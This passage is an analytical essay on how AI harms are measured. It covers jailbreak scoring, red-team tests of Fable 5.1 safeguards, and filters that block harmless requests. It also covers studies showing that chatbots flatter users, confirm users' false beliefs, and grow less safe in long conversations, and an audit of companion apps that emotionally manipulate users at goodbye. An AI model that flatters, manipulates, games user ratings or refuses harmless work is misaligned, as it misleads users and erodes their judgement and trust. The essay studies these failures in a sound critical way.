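The choice of scoring rule and the number of attempts can change a result enormously. Take an imaginary system that fails to refuse 1% of the time, and suppose that a quarter of those replies are usable:

| What counts as success | One attempt | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any reply that isn't a refusal | 1% | 63% |
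| A usable reply | 0.25% | 22% |

All four figures describe the same system, and a headline could quote any of them as its jailbreak rate.

Testers now often require more than compliance before they count a jailbreak as successful. The UK institute required its universal jailbreaks to produce answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, and Anthropic's automated test checks whether an attack works. Even an accurate answer may not help a beginner, so researchers have also run a randomised trial with novices in a real biology laboratory. The institute gives the same caution about its own 10-minute and 7-hour results, because a model's compliance rate doesn't show whether a novice could use the information.

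A newer approach compares a model's reply with what the attacker could have found elsewhere. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government placed export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

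Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and the company's own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model the company tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is correct, the bypass was real but gave attackers almost nothing new. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

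The dispute led Anthropic to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four ratings: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. If the first rating is zero, the jailbreak scores zero overall.

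Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been rated severe because, in the example, no other tool could find it. The same reply would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way is sensible for ranking risks, but it makes the scale a poor measure of brittleness, since the safeguard failed in the same way in both cases.

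It is sometimes unclear whether a jailbreak happened at all, and a screenshot can't settle a dispute about it. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, describes a researcher's examples of dangerous output from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the model hadn't produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

### Outside tests of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic also paid outside testers to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. The testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that its policy allows one of them. Six of the others produced no working attack, and the remaining four produced one only with help from a second, less capable model.

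Whether these four cases count as breaks depends heavily on the definition. Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1 never saw the overall goal and that its individual replies were permissible. This is a fair defence of the filters, which worked as designed. It is less reassuring to a potential victim, because an attack still resulted, although Anthropic expects that weaker models would have done about as well without Fable 5.1.

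Two other companies reported similar results. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. It got useful information on two questions, both from the second group. Zero successes on 100 harmful questions is still compatible with a true success rate of about 3% on such questions.

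Trajectory's test went 74 hours without a universal jailbreak, while the UK institute needed 7 hours to find one in 2025. Guardrails may well be stronger now, but these figures can't show that they are, let alone that they are ten times stronger, because the tests were too different. One team was trying to get answers about biology and the other to build working cyberattacks, with different testers and different rules for success. For a fair comparison, the same team would need to attack both systems on the same tasks, with the same time limit and scoring.

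Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category for Fable 5.1, but says that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

A fair assessment also has to count the harmless requests that safeguards block, because a system that refused everything would pass every test described so far. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

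Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that at launch the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Probably few of those triggers were justified. Suppose the safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions, and one session in a thousand is malicious. Even if they catch every malicious session, 39 of every 40 triggers interrupt a harmless user. The interruption is milder than a refusal because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

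Stronger safeguards can interrupt more legitimate work. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1's filters interrupt defensive security work less often than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. They also caught essentially all the requests in Anthropic's set of harmful cybersecurity examples. That result is encouraging for straightforward misuse, but it doesn't cover requests designed to evade the filters or the weakening of safeguards that can occur in long conversations.

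### Anthropic holds back new models

On 30 November 2026, three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2 to the public, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety measures keep up with development. It will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026).

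Anthropic announced a separate delay, in training its next model, on the same day. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that this delay will last at least six weeks and that no specific incident prompted it. The company may extend it in January if its progress on safety and security is too slow. The length of the release pause instead depends on how well the filters work.

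The pause is informative because holding back a product costs money, and Anthropic knows more about its filters than any outside tester. It suggests that the company doesn't trust its current safeguards with the models it expects to build next. It is weaker evidence about Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had just released with safeguards it described as strong. The company also benefits from appearing careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced these steps, Anthropic's chief executive argues that responsible practices attract recruits and pressure competitors to follow. Outsiders could judge the decision if Anthropic published the filters' failure rate and the rate they must reach before releases resume.

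## Randomised experiments on people who use chatbots

Randomised experiments can show whether a chatbot's flattery changes the people who use it. Testing the model alone can show only that it flatters. Comparing people who already use different chatbots can mislead, because those who like an agreeable chatbot may differ from the rest in other ways. Assigning people to chatbots at random makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so a difference too large for chance must come from the chatbots. Readers need to know exactly how the chatbots differed to interpret the result.

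### Where the "49%" comes from

The best-known experiments on flattery appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorse something a user has done or plans to do. They used two sets of prompts that also appear in ELEPHANT, the benchmark Cheng's team built, and a third set of harmful statements:

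- On the requests for advice, models endorsed the user's action "48% more" than the people who had answered the same requests.
- On the Reddit posts by people judged at fault, models sided with the writer 51% of the time.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The paper's summary says that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the figure for advice questions, 48%, in the same form. Both figures are differences in percentage points. On the advice questions, humans endorsed 39% of users' actions, while models endorsed 87% on average, based on the rates for each model in a table in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Models therefore endorsed users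 more than twice as often as humans did, whereas most readers would take "48% more often" to mean that the models' rate was about 58%.

The figure of 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, it isn't a clean comparison with people, even when read as percentage points. The researchers chose Reddit posts for which the human rate was zero, and the harmful statements have no human answers to compare with. The figure to quote is the 48 points on advice questions.

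Even that figure counts only replies that openly approved or disapproved of what the user did. Most replies did neither, and the researchers left them out. The counts in the earlier version allow a calculation that includes every reply to the advice questions:

| Source of reply | Openly approves | Openly disapproves | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 models, on average | 25% | 3% | 72% |
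| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |

By this count, models approve about twice as often as people and disapprove about one-sixth as often, so a lot of the 87% comes from missing criticism. Mistral 7B and Qwen no longer approve more often than people. On the harmful statements, the 47% falls to about 10% of all replies. Some of the omitted replies approve implicitly, for example by helping with a plan without comment, but human annotators couldn't reliably tell these from neutral ones. Models clearly side with users more than online advisers do, but the size of the difference depends on what counts as taking a side.

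### Two chatbots with fixed opinions

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts. The forum had judged each writer to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read one reply, which either supported the writer or agreed with the forum. The researchers also varied the tone of the reply in the first experiment, and in the second they told some participants that a person had written the reply.

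In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were told to stay polite and empathic.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making amends or changing their own behaviour. These are the differences in average ratings between the people who got the flattering version and those who got the critical one:

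| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The most realistic experiment produced the smallest effects. By a rough calculation from its confidence intervals, the effect was about 0.6 standard deviations on feeling right and about 0.26 on willingness to repair the relationship. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who talked to the flattering chatbot would feel more in the right about 67% of the time and be less willing to repair the relationship about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The flattered group's average willingness stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

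Besides the ratings, the researchers analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after the flattering one.

### Why people trusted the flattering version

In the live chat, people rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people want to see themselves as good, so they like returning to an adviser who confirms this. They also cite research in which people judged algorithms to be fairer after getting a favourable result. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them directly.

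The results indicate that people often failed to recognise flattery as bias. When participants described their chatbot in their own words, 7% of those with the flattering version called it objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those with the critical version. In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

People who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling chatbots as AI is therefore unlikely to help. The tone of the reply made no significant difference to people's judgement either. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, which may be one reason for the effect on repair.

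### Compared with what?

The experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise, rather than from the flattering one making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as approval.

Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, asks what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who would otherwise have asked a loyal friend might have heard much the same thing. It is also unclear whether being less willing to apologise was a bad outcome in the live chat. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts and nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

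The outcomes were also intentions, stated minutes after a single conversation. The experiments did not track whether participants later apologised, damaged the relationship or returned to the chatbot. They are strong evidence that a chatbot's verdict can shift people's immediate judgement of a conflict, but much weaker evidence of lasting damage.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment that Hall and Hart (2026) published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each of 438 people picked a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them, then discussed it with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour.

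People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who got the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot was close to the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

This makes the flattering condition in the *Science* paper look fairly realistic. Cheng and colleagues had made a similar check by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from their live chat. Both models endorsed users at rates much closer to the flattering chatbot's than to the critical one's, but the conversations already contained an experimental chatbot's replies, which may have influenced the models.

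Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and the default chatbot acted much like one set to confirm their guesses. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found considerable sycophancy in its baseline model before the researchers gave it a persona.

The results were close, but the groups may still have differed. If Hall and Hart's groups were equal in size, each had 146 people, and an experiment of that size would often miss differences smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. The learning was also self-reported. People who write more after a challenge may be thinking harder or just defending themselves.

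A harmless conversation on another subject is a better baseline than condemnation. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments on political topics, the second with 1,019 people. The first two included flattering and disagreeable chatbots, an unmodified chatbot, and one that talked about owning dogs and cats. According to the headline, flattery raised people's opinion of themselves, which is consistent with the finding that it makes people more certain they were right in a conflict.

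### Chatbots that help

Other randomised trials have found benefits. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pools studies of adolescents and young adults. Across six of them, stress fell 0.41 standard deviations more among chatbot users than in the control groups (95% interval 0.31 to 0.50). An effect of that size would leave the average chatbot user less stressed than about two-thirds of the control group. Leaving out one large study, which measured stress with a single question, raised the estimate to 0.56.

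These results don't contradict the experiments on flattery, because the stress trials compared chatbots with various control conditions, while Cheng and colleagues compared one chatbot with another. A chatbot could easily be better than no support and worse than a more candid chatbot.

Validation can also be part of good support. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* describes a chatbot built for a randomised trial. It was instructed to "provide validation and empathy", much as a flattering chatbot would, but also to ask follow-up questions and, once the person had explored the problem, suggest ways to improve it. The flattering chatbot in the *Science* paper had to defend the user whatever the story was, and neither version in that study could propose an apology unless the user asked about one.

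### Four weeks with ChatGPT

It takes more than one conversation to find out whether a chatbot draws people into using it too much. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

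The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. These assignments made little clear difference to the four outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, and to see less of other people.

Only the first of these findings relies on random assignment. The researchers didn't decide how much each person used the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. The second explanation could produce a large difference between heavy and light users even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. For example, if 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and half of them become heavy users compared with a tenth of the others, then 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) will be lonely, but only 100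 of the 820 light users (12%) will be. Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes some of this problem, but it doesn't account for people who turn to the chatbot after their lives get worse during the month.

In a companion analysis, Phang and colleagues examined more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Very heavy users again reported more dependence, and a small group of users accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations. These results suggest that the link between heavy use and dependence isn't limited to paid volunteers, but they are also correlational.

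The trial is only indirect evidence about engagement-seeking. The engaging voice was livelier than the neutral one, but the researchers didn't test a chatbot that tried to prolong conversations, as some companion apps do when users say goodbye. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it. To test that, researchers would have to assign some people to stop or reduce their use. To test engagement-seeking, they would have to compare two chatbots that differ only in whether they try to keep the user talking, and record how long people stay and what they give up to do so.

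### Novices in a laboratory

Experiments on people also matter for guardrails, because they can show how much a successful jailbreak would help someone. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call these trials "human uplift studies" and note that they increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating advanced AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study of hands-on laboratory work that could have dangerous uses.

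A trial in the summer of 2025 gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. All of them could search the web, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore tested what people could do with models that had one layer of protection removed, not the guardrails themselves. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

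The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus (a harmless type common in research). Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This null result is less informative than it sounds because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the control group's true rate was 6.6%, the models could have cut success to under 2% or raised it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

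The trial rules out some large effects. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with language models would finish, compared with 12% of the others. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models did, so the true rate for that group is unlikely to be above about 13%. The models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but they may still have helped somewhat.

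Several of the secondary results suggest that they did:

- The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), though none of these differences was statistically significant.
- It did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- A model combining all the tasks, which the researchers fitted after seeing the results, estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with a language model. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect.

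The difference in growing cells became significant (80% against 63%) when the researchers counted only people who attended enough sessions. That comparison is weaker because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups differ again.

Participants with language models rated them as less helpful at the end than near the start, while those without them grew more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and beginners may lack the knowledge to spot such errors. Watching someone handle cells may also teach more than reading about it.

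The advantage was much clearer on biology problems that people solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's "4.16×" is an odds ratio; accuracy rose about three and a half times. Together, the two studies suggest that acquiring knowledge was less of an obstacle to laboratory work in 2025 than applying it by hand.

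That balance may change if better models make fewer errors in DNA sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles Hong and colleagues observed, or if users get better at asking for help. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because they didn't give participants specialised biology tools or software built around the models. But they also supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the work, and an outsider would have to manage all of that alone. The trial sets a baseline for mid-2025 models. Measuring the risk from a current model would take another trial, preferably with more participants or easier tasks so that more people finish.

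## What developers and outside observers see in systems in use

Researchers use experiments and benchmarks to test chatbots in situations they have chosen. The companies that run the products also see ordinary use, and they publish some of what they find, mostly in blog posts whose claims outsiders can't check. Outside observers can test the products the public uses, but they see only the replies to their own messages.

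### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a chatbot in use is an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), who writes a blog about language models, called that account "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published a much more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

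The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the company's automated tests generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the good numbers, and it went with the numbers. Events then moved quickly:

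- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, to limit the damage.
- On Monday 28 April, it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
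- By 30 April, it had published its first explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the reaction from users that preceded it.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a great many people may have received flattering replies in those few days.

The update almost certainly caused the extra flattery, because the two arrived together and OpenAI dealt with the problem by restoring the old version. It is much less certain which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that the user ratings "likely" amplified the shift. Testing this would require training the same update with and without the ratings, which OpenAI doesn't report having done.

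Outsiders could see the flattering replies and the return of the old version, but they have only OpenAI's account of the reward signals, the user trial results and the testers' warnings. That account is fairly credible because it makes the company look bad, though OpenAI still chose what to include.

The user trial missed the problem because such trials count thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings by flattering people will also do well in such a trial. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when the trial results look good.

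### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

To measure how often something happens in real use, companies have a language model read large numbers of conversations and label them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, gives these estimates:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
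| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures in the suicide row aren't quite comparable, because the one for users counts only explicit signs and the one for messages also counts implicit ones. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. These numbers can't be added together because the groups overlap.

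These figures count users who show signs of distress, though news reports could easily present them as harm done by ChatGPT. Many of those users would have been distressed without it, and the chatbot may have answered them well. The emotional attachment figure comes closest to measuring an effect of the product, but it doesn't show that the chatbot encouraged the attachment.

Classifier errors also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose that 500 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags just 0.03% of everyone else will flag about 700 people, 300 of them wrongly. OpenAI would then report a rate of 0.07%, although the true rate is 0.05%. But a classifier that missed half of the real cases and never raised a false alarm would report the same 0.07% when the true rate was 0.14%. OpenAI acknowledges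 the problem and says it tolerates some false positives to catch more real cases. It doesn't publish how often the classifier makes either kind of error, so readers can't correct the figures.

The same post reports how much an update to GPT-5 improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, it gives three quite different results:

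- In real traffic, replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines became 65% less common than with the August version of GPT-5.
- On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of replies that met the guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%.
- Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, on 677 replies, found 39% fewer undesirable ones.

All three point to a real improvement, but they differ in baseline, material and grader, so none gives a definitive measure of its size. The clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies across the three subjects. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 27% doesn't mean that ChatGPT had been failing three-quarters of its distressed users. In its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

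The 65% reduction is the only one of the three figures that comes from real use, and it is a relative change. It could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many people in distress got a bad answer.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, some of which led to lawsuits, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

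An admission like this is good evidence that the failure exists, because the company had reason not to disclose it. The company didn't report how often the failure occurs or how long a conversation runs before it starts. The admission also casts doubt on guardrail tests that send one request and grade one reply, since a model could pass all of them and still fail someone who has been talking to it for hours.

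By October, OpenAI had built a test from long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on it. That is encouraging given the difficulty, but the models could still fail in almost one in twenty of these conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports further gains, with safe replies in long conversations improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases where the user might harm somebody else. The company also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others.

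Like the earlier percentages, these give the relative change without the starting rate. A 50% improvement in safe replies could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The post contains no new estimate of how many users show signs of distress, so readers can't tell whether the October 2025 rates have changed.

### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

Anthropic has published a more detailed study of the same kind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a chatbot could leave people less in charge of their own lives: distorting their beliefs about reality, making their moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner.

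In the analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe on each of the three risks. Finally, the system grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so that the researchers never had to read private chats.

The most common severe problem was distortion of beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some groups of conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed they were being stalked or spied on, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, it agreed with users who believed they were prophets or gods. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe distortion of beliefs.

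The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Someone who mostly asks for relationship advice therefore faces a much higher risk than the overall rate.

Most of these conversations show only a potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had acted on a false belief. In 0.018%, they found signs that users regretted sending a message Claude had written for them. Some users had sent such messages to partners and relatives, then complained that "it wasn't me".

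Sharma and colleagues describe these two rates as probable lower bounds, because people who regret something may never come back to tell the chatbot. That reason is sound, but the conclusion also assumes that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged two conversations in 10,000, that alone could account for the entire 0.018%. When the researchers compared the classifier's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of each other, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A conversation that people rated moderate and the classifier rated severe would count as agreement, yet the headline rates depend on that distinction.

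Sampling error, in contrast, is small. With 1.5 million conversations, the 95% interval around 0.076% is about 0.072% to 0.080%. This narrow interval makes the figure look far more certain than it is, because it accounts only for sampling error.

Two further results bear on the GPT-4o episode. Conversations with at least a moderate risk got more thumbs-up ratings than average, which suggests that training on such ratings would reward some of the risky behaviour the study describes. This is only a correlation, though, and people who come looking for agreement may simply rate more generously. Flattering agreement was also the most common way Claude distorted users' beliefs. Most of the groups with this problem got worse as the conversation went on. That fits OpenAI's admission about long conversations, but users were also making bolder claims, so weaker safeguards may not be the reason.

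Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to the new models, since different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust the chatbot with more personal matters.

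OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates can't be used to rank the two companies because OpenAI measures distress in people and counts users in a week, while Anthropic mostly measures what the chatbot did and counts conversations.

### Can outsiders check?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies on its usage data, through the same kind of tool. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each got an analysis of about 250,000 conversations and was free to publish unflattering results. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had published independent studies of an AI company's own data (Anthropic, 2026).

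The researchers still couldn't read any conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and they received categories and percentages. Anthropic also paid for the runs and left out business and API customers. The company admits that the results depend on how a question is worded and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the text. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

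This is a serious limitation for studying the failures covered here. In Beesetty's experiment on maths problems, the judge model's errors were found only because people could read the transcripts. Stanford studied how people divide work with Claude, Oxford how they feel while using it, and METR how much time it saves programmers. None of the three groups set out to measure sycophancy or fabrication, so the published rates for flattery and distress still come only from the companies.

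A better arrangement would let outside reviewers read a random sample of conversations from users who consented, including conversations the classifier didn't flag. A few thousand would be enough to estimate how many flags are wrong. Finding the cases the classifier misses would take many more, because they are rare.

### When a user says goodbye

The best evidence for engagement-seeking comes from outside the companies. In 2025, marketing researchers tested how six companion apps, which offer users a chatbot as a friend or partner, respond when somebody tries to leave. They ran 200 conversations per app, with GPT-4o playing the user for four exchanges. They then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. Two people judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation.

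| App | Manipulative replies |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the chatbot would suffer, hinting that the user would miss out on something, and role-playing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

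The paper's abstract describes manipulation in 37% of "1,200 real farewells", which is misleading in two ways. The users were simulated, and 37% is the average for the five apps that gave manipulative replies. Across all 1,200 replies, the rate is 31%. Both rates are per goodbye, and only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye in three sets of real conversations that the team examined. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often, they would get a manipulative reply in roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations.

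Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, showed none of this behavior, so a companion app doesn't have to act this way. The other five apps earn more when people stay, which fits the idea that commercial incentives matter. But this compares only one app with five, and the audit can't show that any company trained its chatbot to keep users from leaving. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may try to keep users from leaving even if the developer did nothing to encourage it.

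The researchers also tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a purpose-built AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Across the experiments, manipulation increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because a polite farewell gives people almost no reason to write again. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, rather than enjoyment. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, which suggests that companies using them may lose users in the long run.

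This experiment assigned replies at random, so it is much stronger evidence about engagement than the OpenAI and MIT trial, which didn't test a chatbot that tried to keep people talking. But it covers companion apps and provides little evidence about general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which the audit left out.

OpenAI wrote in an August 2025 post that "our goal isn't to hold people's attention", and ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. But according to the company's account of the GPT-4o update, its user trials look at patterns of use, so engagement can influence which version gets released even if nobody intends to increase it.

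General assistants often end a reply by offering to do more, and it is hard to say when this becomes engagement-seeking. An offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list may be what the user needs next. A hint that the chatbot has left out "one surprising trick" is closer to the companion apps' tactics, because the chatbot is withholding something to get another message. Developers could test the effect of such endings by removing them for a random group of users. If that group got as much done as other users in fewer messages, the endings were mostly prolonging the conversation.

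### AI answers about the news

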